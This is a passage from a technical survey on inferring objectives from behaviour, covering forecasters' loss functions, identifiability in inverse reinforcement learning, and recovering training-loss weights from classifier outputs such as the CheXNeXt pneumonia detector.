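Despite these two families, Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that an observer can usually infer a loss from forecasts, provided the forecaster chooses only among outcomes that can occur. They consider all continuous losses under which a forecaster who is certain of the outcome forecasts that outcome. The losses that an observer can't recover form a tiny part of this class, much as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

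With three possible outcomes, for example, the loss consists of six numbers, one for each way of being wrong. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the forecasts, so the observer needs five independent equations to find the loss up to scale. Each equation comes from a set of probabilities at which the forecaster is indifferent between two forecasts. There are usually five such equations, but only four if the forecaster is ever indifferent between all three forecasts while one of the outcomes is impossible.

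Absolute error has this kind of tie. If the outcome will be 0 or 10 with equal probability, forecasts of 0, 5 and 10 all have an expected loss of 5. A slight change to the loss can break the tie and make recovery possible. Losses that prevent recovery are rare among all possible losses, but researchers often assume them, since absolute error and its asymmetric versions are among the most common in forecasting.

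Recovery also requires a wide variety of situations. If every distribution a forecaster faces is symmetric, the mean equals the median, and even squared and absolute error give identical forecasts. To guarantee recovery of every loss outside the exceptional set, Lieli and Stinchcombe use a sequence of situations that comes arbitrarily close to every possible distribution, together with every possible set of outcomes. They also show that much of this variety is necessary. For example, for each outcome, the forecaster must sometimes be almost certain that it will occur.

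Some outcomes must also be impossible at times. Suppose two diagnostic systems choose between diseases A, B and C, with these losses (the first system's before the slash, the second's after it):

| Answer | Truth is A | Truth is B | Truth is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| C | 1 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 |

The numbers follow a construction by Lieli and Stinchcombe. Both systems answer B if B's probability is at least A's plus twice C's. They answer C if C's probability is at least A's plus twice B's. Otherwise they answer A, a safe compromise. The two systems agree on every case as long as all three answers are available.

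Now suppose a test rules out A, so the systems can no longer give that answer. The first system answers C whenever C is more likely than B, while the second does so only if the probability of C is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. A case in which C has a probability of 53 percent therefore distinguishes the two systems, which no amount of data from ordinary cases could do.

### The deficit forecasts again

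The original study of deficit forecasts by the IMF and the OECD estimated α on the assumption that the loss depended only on the forecast error. With p = 1, the only loss in the piecewise linear family that satisfies this assumption has ψ(y) = y. Lieli and colleagues replaced this function with ψ(y) = sign(y)|y|ᵇ, where b can be any positive number.

Changing b while α stays the same can reverse whether forecasting too high or too low is worse. For example, when α = 0.5 and the outcome is 1, forecasting 2 is three times as bad as forecasting 0 if b = 2, but forecasting 0 is about 2.4 times as bad as forecasting 2 if b = 0.5. A forecaster with either objective would still report the median every time.

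The statistical method can't determine b either. Its conditions for a given b are the same as those for b = 1, except that each instrument is multiplied by the size of the forecast raised to the power b − 1. Since forecasters know their own forecasts, that product is also a valid instrument for the loss with b = 1. The same calculation can therefore be interpreted as using either a different loss or a different instrument.

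For the IMF's forecasts of the French deficit, Lieli and colleagues estimated α at between 0.46 (with b = 0.25) and 0.33 (with b = 3). None of the estimates differed significantly from 0.5. If b is 1, the estimates are consistent with a symmetric loss. For any other b, an α of 0.5 means an asymmetric loss whose direction depends on b.

In *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023) repeated the exercise for all the countries and both institutions. With b = 1, her tests rejected α = 0.5 in only 10 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent in the original study. She could not obtain the original data, and her sample covers 1980 to 2017 while the original ended in 2001, which may explain part of the difference. The rejection rate averaged 25 percent across five values of b and reached 46 percent at b = 3. For the United States, Germany, France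 and Canada, she plotted loss functions that fit the same forecasts but are asymmetric in opposite directions.

She concludes that α is still meaningful if there is good reason to believe that only the size and direction of the error matter. That belief needs an argument from outside the data, and in some settings it looks doubtful. Monostoriné Grolmusz points out that an inflation error of one point may mean something different to a central bank when inflation is 3 percent than when it is 9 percent. The four-to-one ratio for the Federal Reserve depends on the same assumption, because a similar change of weights works for the squared version of the loss.

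### Rewards that share a best policy

An agent's behaviour is harder to interpret than a forecast, because each action reflects both the reward it brings now and the value of the states it leads to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguity that no experiment could remove and ambiguity caused by watching the agent in too few environments.

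A reward of zero everywhere belongs to the first kind because it fits an optimal agent's behaviour in any number of environments. This is a weak reason for scepticism, since an agent with nothing to gain would have no reason to behave consistently. The softmax model rules out a zero reward, because a softmax agent with that reward would choose at random.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh prove this for every environment of the kind they study, in which the agent acts forever. If the agent can end the task, adding a constant can change optimal behaviour. The carpet robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger. If we added 2 to each reward, it would gain 1 point per step and do best never to reach the charger. Scale can also matter for a softmax agent, since doubling its rewards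 has the same effect as doubling β. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale.

The most important ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The shaped reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This shaping adds a state's potential, Φ, to the reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the two cancel along any path. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't affect that.

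Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the other one, and earns 1 for each step it stays in room B. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 12, the numbers are:

| Room | Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q | Q with shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A | Move to B | 0 | 10.8 | 9 | 9 |
| B | Stay | 1 | −0.2 | 10 | −2 |
| B | Move to A | 0 | −12 | 8.1 | −3.9 |

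Under the first reward, the robot benefits from being in room B. Under the shaped reward, it gets a large bonus for entering and a small penalty for every step it stays. The robot goes to room B and stays there under both rewards, even though they look like different motives. The difference in Q between the two actions is 0.9 in room A and 1.9 in room B under either reward, so a softmax robot would also make each mistake equally often under both.

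Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of the reward remains undetermined when the agent follows the maximum-entropy model. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The agent's choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because they must sum to 1 in each state. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, and Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of state values is compatible with the observed policy. For the robot, two of the four rewards remain undetermined.

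### A map of what each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward can't be detected from each kind of data, even with unlimited data. Besides shaping, they describe redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their expected value the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. An agent that maximizes expected reward behaves the same whether the rewards for reaching those states are 1 and 1 or 10 and −8, because both pairs average 1.

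Their main results, for a single known environment, are:

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| A softmax or maximum-entropy agent's choice probabilities, and β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Softmax comparisons between complete histories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to transitions the agent can't reach |
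| Softmax comparisons between histories of any length | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons between histories of any length | Changes of scale and to impossible transitions, and in some environments more |

The last two rows differ only in whether the person making the comparisons ever errs. As with the carpet penalty, the version with errors reveals more, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two histories are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that human choices rarely follow the softmax formula perfectly.

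An optimal agent makes no errors, and an observer who sees only its actions also can't determine its rewards in any states it never enters. Those rewards could be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough to make entering those states worthwhile.

### Watching an agent in several environments

A second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, slightly less than x. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how that value compares with x's.

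If the observer can choose any environment, a simple procedure recovers the reward at every state, up to scale and a constant:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, and keep the winners until only the best state remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst.
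3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30 percent chance of the best state, the reward is 30 percent of the way from worst to best.

One environment can test many states at once, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty. About 20 environments are enough for 100 states and a precision of 1 percent of the range. The method is similar to searching for the threshold in yes-or-no decisions, but it uses gambles instead of borderline cases.

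Few observers have that much control. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best of more than a thousand attempts to infer the reward from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible was effective.

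Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices are noisy in a known way, observing it in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two discount rates, identifies its reward up to a constant. The robot in the two rooms shows why a second discount rate helps. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a softmax robot in room A moves to B with probability 71 percent under either reward. A less patient robot with γ = 0.5 would do so with probability 62 percent under the original reward and 99.5 percent under the shaped one.

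Cao and colleagues' condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to verify directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the condition fails when one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same reward. The agent then behaves identically under two different rewards in both environments.

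Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate in practice. If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the observed frequencies can become large errors in the estimated reward. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the earlier identifiability results also all assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step, so they don't cover the agent that plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100.

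### Which ambiguities matter in new situations

An ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same answer to the question being asked. For example, shaping is harmless to someone who only wants to reproduce the robot's best behaviour in the same two rooms. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain results, because knowing that a person prefers A to B and B to C doesn't show whether they would prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C.

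Two piecewise linear losses with the same α always lead to the same forecasts, so predicting what a forecaster will do doesn't require knowing which of them it has. The difference does matter for estimating how much the forecaster would pay to avoid a particular error.

Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is harder. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a rule that fits past behaviour can fail under the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason to seek the actual reward rather than any reward that fits.

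Because of redistribution, a reward inferred from old data can be badly wrong in a new environment. The rewards of 1 and 1 and the rewards of 10 and −8 were equivalent when both results were equally likely. If the first result becomes 60 percent likely, the averages are 1 and 2.8. With rewards of 100 and −98, which also fitted the old data, the average becomes 20.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, even slightly, the old data place essentially no limit on the average reward in the new environment. This applies only if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, since redistribution is impossible when the reward depends only on the state and the action.

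Shaping can then cause trouble if the observer ties the bonus to the wrong event. In its original form, with the bonus tied to arriving in room B, shaping preserves the best behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor. But an observer might attach the inferred 10.8 points to the attempt to move, which fits equally well when every attempt succeeds. If the door from A to B then starts to jam half the time, a robot in room B should still stay there under the true reward, but under the inferred reward it should keep leaving, because it earns 10.8 points for every push on the door, including failed ones.

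Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the full reward, however many agents or environments they study, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent that can't influence the weather acts the same whether or not it strongly prefers sunshine. Stock prices are another of their examples, though prices may not stay independent of the agent's actions. The behavior of a trading program too small to move the market wouldn't show whether it values high prices for their own sake, but the same program could act on that preference if it had enough money to move prices.

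## Do a trained classifier's errors reveal the loss it was trained on?

A classifier's errors can reveal how its training loss weighted false positives against false negatives, provided that the classifier outputs probabilities and nobody adjusted them after training. Researchers can test this inference directly, which they can't do with a central bank or a taxi driver, because a classifier's training loss is written in the code. They can change the loss, retrain the classifier, and check whether the loss they infer from its outputs matches the one they used.

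### The best output under a weighted loss

The pneumonia detector CheXNeXt gives each X-ray a score, a, between 0 and 1. Developers usually train such a network with cross-entropy loss, which is −log a if the patient has pneumonia and −log(1 − a) if not. For a patient with pneumonia, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Class weights multiply the first formula by β and the second by 1 − β, so β = 0.99 gives the 99-to-1 weighting.

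Let γ be the posterior probability of pneumonia. The expected loss from a score of a is

−βγ log a − (1 − β)(1 − γ) log(1 − a)

Its slope is zero when βγ/a = (1 − β)(1 − γ)/(1 − a), which gives the best score:

a = βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The odds of the best score are the true odds multiplied by β/(1 − β). With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, and the best score is the posterior itself. With β = 0.99 it is 99:

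| True probability | Best score, β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1.27% | 1.27% | 2.9% | 10% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that the same formula holds for squared error and for any other smooth loss whose unweighted version makes the posterior the best score. One can therefore infer β from the scores, but not which of these losses the developers weighted. Similarly, a forecast of the mean is compatible with every Bregman loss.

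### Working back to the weight

Solving the formula for β gives

β/(1 − β) = (odds of the score) / (true odds)

Suppose a network gives each X-ray in a group a score of 56 percent, and 1.27 percent of them show pneumonia. The odds of the score are 0.56/0.44 = 1.273, and the true odds are 0.0127/0.9873 = 0.01286. The ratio of the first to the second is 99, so β is 0.99.

With yes-or-no decisions, the main obstacle was that the observer had to know the posterior in each case. Scores largely remove this obstacle, because an observer with a labelled test set can group the cases by score and count how many in each group are positive.

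A single group always fits some β, so the test is whether all groups imply the same one. Deep networks would often fail this test because they are overconfident, with scores too close to 0 and 1. For example, an overconfident network trained without weights might give a score of 5.9 percent to cases with a true probability of 20 percent, which implies a β of 0.2, and a score of 94.1 percent to cases with a true probability of 80 percent, which implies a β of 0.8. An observer who looked only at the second group would wrongly conclude that the loss weighted misses four times as heavily as false alarms.

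Even when all the groups agree, the inferred β may not come from the loss. Caplin and colleagues point out that rebalancing the training data distorts scores in the same way as weighting the loss. If there is one positive case for every ten negative ones, repeating each positive case ten times has the same effect on the best scores as a β of 10/11. A wrong base rate can also have the same effect as a weight. If developers train a network without weights at a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, then use it where 1.27 percent do, the network's scores there will imply a β of about 0.987, provided the disease looks the same in both places. From the scores alone, an observer can't tell a loss that penalizes misses heavily from an overestimate of how common the disease is.

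### The test on CheXNeXt

To test the theory on a real network, Caplin and colleagues retrained a version of CheXNeXt that detects only pneumonia, using 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. They set the weight β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and also trained without weighting. They trained at least 400 networks for each weight. For every X-ray, they averaged the scores from networks that had not seen it in training, which removed much of the randomness of individual training runs.

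They wanted to know whether the scores were the best ones for the training loss, given what the networks had learned. They call scores loss-calibrated if replacing one score with another wherever it occurs would never lower the loss. For example, the scores are not loss-calibrated if changing every 0.3 to 0.2 would lower it. This is a modest requirement because it treats all X-rays with the same score alike, so a network could miss obvious signs of disease and still meet it.

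The researchers divided the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared the pneumonia rate in each group with the rate implied by the formula. The unweighted scores matched the actual rates. The weighted scores increasingly overstated them as β rose, by about as much as the formula predicts. Anyone who read the 0.99 version's scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the chance of pneumonia, but someone who knew the formula could recover both the probabilities and the weight.

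The evidence for this is graphical, and averaging the networks' scores probably improved the fit. Caplin and colleagues note that combining networks reduces overconfidence, and suggest that this is why they did not see the poor calibration other researchers had found in deep networks. A hospital that runs a single network may get scores that no β fits.

### Two theories of what a network learns

Loss calibration concerns only how a network turns what it has learned into scores. Caplin and colleagues also compare two theories of how the loss affects what the network learns.

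The first, capacity-constrained learning, assumes a fixed set of things the network could learn, from which training picks whatever gives the lowest loss. The second, costly learning, adds a cost to each way of learning, and training picks the lowest sum of loss and cost. Costly learning comes from the economics of rational inattention, which studies people who could find out more but don't think it worth the effort. A network's pseudo-cost corresponds to that effort and need not reflect electricity or computing time.

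To test the theories, the researchers ask how well a network trained with one loss would do on another. They first undo the original weighting to recover the network's posteriors, then convert these into the best scores for the new loss. Let G(m, n) be the resulting loss, where m is the loss used for judging and n is the loss used for training. Capacity-constrained learning requires

G(m, m) ≤ G(m, n) for every m and n

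If another network's knowledge gave a lower loss, it was in the feasible set, and training should have picked it. Costly learning requires only that there are costs K for which

G(m, m) + K(m) ≤ G(m, n) + K(n) for every m and n

A small example from Caplin and colleagues shows how data can violate both:

| | Using what network 1 learned | Using what network 2 learned |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
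| Loss 2 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Researchers trained network 2 on loss 2, but network 1's knowledge gives a lower value of that loss, which rules out capacity-constrained learning. Costly learning could explain this if network 1's knowledge cost at least 0.04 more than network 2's. But then training on loss 1 should have produced network 2's knowledge instead, since that would have saved at least 0.04 in cost and added only 0.025 to the loss, so no costs fit both results. If the top right entry had been 0.230, any cost difference between 0.04 and 0.055 would have fit both.

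With more than two losses, the same reasoning applies to every cycle of networks. Suppose each network's learned information is replaced with what the next one learned, and the last network's with what the first learned. The total cost of learning stays the same, so costly learning is possible only if no such cycle lowers the total loss.

### Results for the pneumonia detector

Caplin and colleagues obtained these losses for the three weights:

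| Judged by | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with β = 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Loss with β = 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Loss with β = 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The networks trained with β = 0.7 have the lowest loss in every row, even when evaluated with β = 0.9 or 0.99. The test therefore rejects capacity-constrained learning (p = 0.001). The differences are tiny, however. Under the 0.99 loss, training with 0.7 lowers the loss by only about 0.4 percent.

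The estimates are barely consistent with costly learning. If the networks trained with 0.7 and 0.9 exchanged what they had learned, the loss would rise by 2.548 hundred-thousandths for the first and fall by 2.529 hundred-thousandths for the second. The rise exceeds the fall, as the theory requires, but the difference is less than 1 percent of either change. When the researchers resampled their data, only 53 percent of the samples satisfied this condition.

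They reply that the data could easily have failed the test, since matching what the networks learned to the three losses in any other way would have violated it. In an earlier presentation, Caplin and colleagues reported that 83.3 percent of randomly generated data sets failed. This shows that the test is hard to pass, but not that costly learning is true. The experiment gives good evidence against the first theory but does not rule out the second.

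If costly learning is right, the data also limit the possible pseudo-costs. Caplin and colleagues found that learning must cost most with β = 0.7 and least with β = 0.99. They interpret this to mean that a lower weight on pneumonia puts more weight on healthy patients, who are far more common, so learning more about them is worth a higher cost. The pseudo-costs might arise from parts of the training program that respond to the loss, such as a rule that stops training when the loss no longer improves. They suggest checking whether the inferred costs match running time or energy use, to see whether "cost" is more than a convenient description.

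### When the right weights give a worse result

The loss affected learning much more in the study by Autor and colleagues. They used 91,324 X-rays with a single label each and trained networks to choose among all the labels, not just pneumonia or no pneumonia. They used a different type of network, a vision transformer, for the everyday images, which came from the standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each case, one class had 99 times the weight of any other.

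After unweighted training, they adjusted the predictions by multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Averaged over five runs, this gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every case:

| Class with the higher weight | Weighted training | Unweighted training, then adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
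| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The worst adjusted run beat the best weighted run on every task except infiltration. Adjustment improved final decisions less, because a better probability often leads to the same decision. On a weighted measure of correct answers, adjustment raised the pneumonia result from 0.292 to 0.309 and the cat result from 0.988 to 0.989, but made no difference on average for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

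A small example shows how much the weighting changes the incentive to learn. Suppose a network gives the same score to two equally large groups of X-rays and could learn to tell them apart. The table shows how much the average loss would fall if it did, with both losses scaled to be equal for a network that knows only the 1.27 percent base rate:

| Groups to distinguish | Unweighted loss falls by | 99-to-1 loss falls by |
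|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% risk | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| 0.5% and 2% risk | 0.0024 | 0.0051 |

Under the weighted loss, the best scores for risks of 20 and 60 percent are close together, at 96 and 99 percent. At very low risks, the weighted loss rewards learning more than the unweighted loss. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this and say weighted training could conceivably work better where the initial learning is very easy.

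Statistical noise is another possible explanation. Only about 0.3 percent of the training X-rays, roughly 200 images, were labeled as pneumonia, and weighting so few examples heavily makes training depend heavily on their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument from statistics, that unweighted estimates are often more precise. They object that unweighted training should then do better than weighted training even without adjusted predictions, and it did worse. But unadjusted predictions would do badly on a 99-to-1 loss however well the network had learned, so the comparison doesn't rule out noise.

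The gap was also much smaller in the earlier CheXNeXt experiment. Autor and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem grows with the number of classes. They may be right, but the earlier experiment averaged many networks for each X-ray, which would also shrink a gap caused by noise.

### Errors mix learning and deciding

The two pneumonia networks both produce scores meant for a 99-to-1 loss, but they make different errors because one learned to distinguish the X-rays better. An observer who attributed the different errors to different objectives would be wrong.

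If both networks' scores are loss-calibrated, the inversion formula returns a β of 0.99 for each. The first network was trained with this β, but the second network's developers used an unweighted loss and added the weights afterwards. Conversely, if developers train with β = 0.99 and then correct the scores to match the true probabilities, the formula returns 0.5. The formula recovers the loss for which the final outputs are best, which is part of the effective objective. To infer the training loss, an observer also has to know what happened to the outputs after training.

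The training loss also affects how well a network distinguishes the cases, but this effect is hard to use as evidence. In the CheXNeXt experiment, it was a fraction of a percent, and the researchers could measure it only by retraining the network with different loss weights. An observer with a single finished network would have nothing to compare it with. If the network distinguished the cases poorly, the cause might be the loss weights, too little data, or a network that was too small.

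### Treating the objective as unknown

The experiments so far use a known loss and infer the cost of learning. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) treat both as unknown in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*. Their utility function assigns a value to each combination of true class and answer, and they look for utilities and learning costs that would make the observed errors the best choice.

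The researchers tested 200 networks of five designs on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. For each design and training schedule, they compared 20 networks trained for different lengths of time. They checked whether the errors were consistent with networks that maximize some utility minus a penalty for acquiring information. This requires two sets of inequalities to hold. The first requires that no network could do better by exchanging one answer for another, given what it had learned. The second requires that no network would do better with what another had learned, after subtracting the penalty. All five designs satisfied both sets.

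The inequalities are easier to satisfy when the observer may choose the utility. A utility of zero everywhere satisfies them trivially, and some cost of learning can always explain a single network. Even useful networks place only loose limits on the utility. Suppose that when a network answers "truck", 90 percent of the images are trucks and 5 percent are cars. "Truck" remains the better answer unless recognizing a car is worth more than 18 times as much as recognizing a truck. A more accurate network is consistent with an even wider range of utilities.

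Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy state plainly that their method returns a set of utilities that all explain the data equally well. To get a single answer, they choose the sparsest one, roughly the one with the fewest and smallest values. For a network design called VGG16, it valued correct answers as follows:

| How often training halves its step size | Trucks | Ships | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 epochs | 170.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 |
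| Every 30 epochs | 11.9 | 146.0 | 297.6 |
| Every 40 epochs | 17.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. From the first row, they conclude that VGG16 prioritizes trucks about 100 times as much as ships. But in the second row, ships have 12 times the priority of trucks, even though the schedules differ only in how quickly the training steps shrink. The numbers probably depend more on which utility the sparsity rule selected than on any stable priority of the network.

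The recovered utilities can still be useful for prediction. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with several levels of added noise, estimated a utility at each level, and interpolated between them to predict accuracy at a new level. The predictions for individual classes were off by at most 5.9 percentage points. The value of this result depends on how much it improves on interpolating the accuracies directly. *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization*, by Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain, extended the work to about 500 experiments and again recovered a set of possible explanations.

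Fixing the form of the loss in advance avoids much of this ambiguity. In the CheXNeXt experiment, the observer knew the form and had to find only one number, β, whereas an unrestricted utility with ten classes has 100 numbers to find.

### Systems without a single loss

All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and their developers can write down the loss that trained them. A chatbot is usually trained in several stages with different objectives, such as predicting text and then earning a high reward from a model of people's preferences. Instructions in a prompt can also change its behaviour without further training. If an observer inferred from a chatbot's answers that it treats a missed emergency as four times as bad as a false alarm, the training code might contain no number to check this against.

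Autor and colleagues analyze only classification, not systems that interact with people or act over many steps, so success with CheXNeXt doesn't show that the same inference would work for a chatbot or an agent. They also don't claim that their classifiers themselves optimize for anything, a possibility they associate with richer systems such as language models. An observer can still estimate an effective objective for such a system, but must test whether it predicts the system's decisions in new cases.

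## How can a wrong objective be told apart from a lack of ability or information?

An observer can't separate a system's objective from its competence just by watching it, because different combinations of the two can always explain the same behavior. To separate them, the observer needs an assumption about how the system decides, or an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different errors.

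The carpet robot illustrates the problem. It takes the long route, which adds two steps, on 80 percent of its trips. With β = 1, the softmax model gave a carpet penalty of 3.4 steps. For other values of β, the penalty is 2 + (ln 4)/β. If β is 2, so that the robot is more sensitive to differences between routes, the penalty is about 2.7. If β is 0.5, it is about 4.8. A negative β describes a robot that tends to choose the worse route. With β = −1, the penalty is only 0.6, so the carpet is the better route and the robot chooses wrongly on four trips out of five. All these combinations fit the 80 percent equally well, and more trips over the same two routes wouldn't distinguish between them.

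The robot may also be making no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same softmax formula from a different assumption. They assume the decision-maker always picks the best option but knows things that researchers can't observe, so its choices look random to them. Each trip over the carpet might have been the right decision because someone was blocking the long route that day.

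### Any goal fits if the decision model is free

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every reward function is compatible with an agent's behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The observer can pair any reward function with a decision model that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

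This matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever they do, some reward function fits the agent's behaviour and makes their result fall short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the decision model and the reward. For the carpet robot, the candidates include:

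| Decision model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the better route | −1 per step, −3.4 for crossing the carpet |
| Usually picks the worse route | +1 per step, +3.4 for crossing the carpet |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |

The third and fourth explanations are empty but short. Any program that contains a decision model and a reward can generate the behaviour by applying the model to the reward. A few extra lines turn that program into either explanation, so neither can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. The second explanation is the first with both signs reversed, so it is about as long as the first.

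Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these arguments mostly qualitative and present the conclusion as a conjecture.

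This is the weakest step, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one if the behaviour is complicated. If human behaviour comes from preferences distorted by biases, the shortest program that generates it may contain both, and the empty explanations would then be slightly longer. But this objection doesn't affect the second row of the table. Someone relying on simplicity alone would still have almost no reason to believe that the robot avoids the carpet rather than likes it and is bad at getting there.

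### Replies to the argument

Watching an agent in more environments resolves much of the ambiguity about its objective if it is a perfect optimizer, but it doesn't help distinguish a wrong objective from a lack of ability. In every environment, an agent that maximizes a reward acts exactly like one that minimizes the negative of that reward.

A second reply is to penalize slow programs as well as long ones. This would count against the fourth explanation, which recomputes the robot's behaviour for each action it considers. But the third runs as fast as the behaviour itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe a way to speed up the fourth. Others have suggested requiring the decision model and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the empty explanations, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

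The remaining option is to make assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are plausible. They argue that people must already share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. For the robot, two mild assumptions narrow the possibilities. Assuming that better actions are more likely than worse ones rules out the second row of the table, and assuming that the reward has to influence the behaviour rules out the third. But these assumptions determine only the direction of the preference. If β can be any positive number, the carpet penalty could be any number above 2.

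An observer of an AI system can often support such assumptions with evidence from its training, which an observer of humans lacks. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so a system with a high training score is very unlikely to be a competent minimizer of that score. But many objectives are compatible with a high score, and the observer can't tell from the training record which of them the system has.

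### How much inefficiency an asymmetric loss can hide

Economists face the same ambiguity when a forecaster's errors don't average zero. Elliott and colleagues calculated how much misuse of information has the same effect on the standard tests as a given asymmetry in the loss. For a rational forecaster with the loss function from their earlier work and p = 2,

average error = (1 − 2α) × average size of the errors

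With α = 0.4, over-predictions are 1.5 times as bad as under-predictions. If the errors average 1 point in size, the best forecasts are 0.2 points too low on average. A forecaster with symmetric loss makes the same average error if the model is 0.2 points too low. The two causes can also cancel out. If a forecaster with α = 0.4 uses a model that is about 0.2 points too high, the errors average roughly zero and the standard test does not detect either cause.

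In calculations matched to survey data, a bias of up to 3.5 standard errors was almost undetectable when the loss was asymmetric enough, although a bias of 2 standard errors is normally enough to reject rationality. Conversely, a rational forecaster with a strongly asymmetric loss had a 90 percent chance of failing the rationality test.

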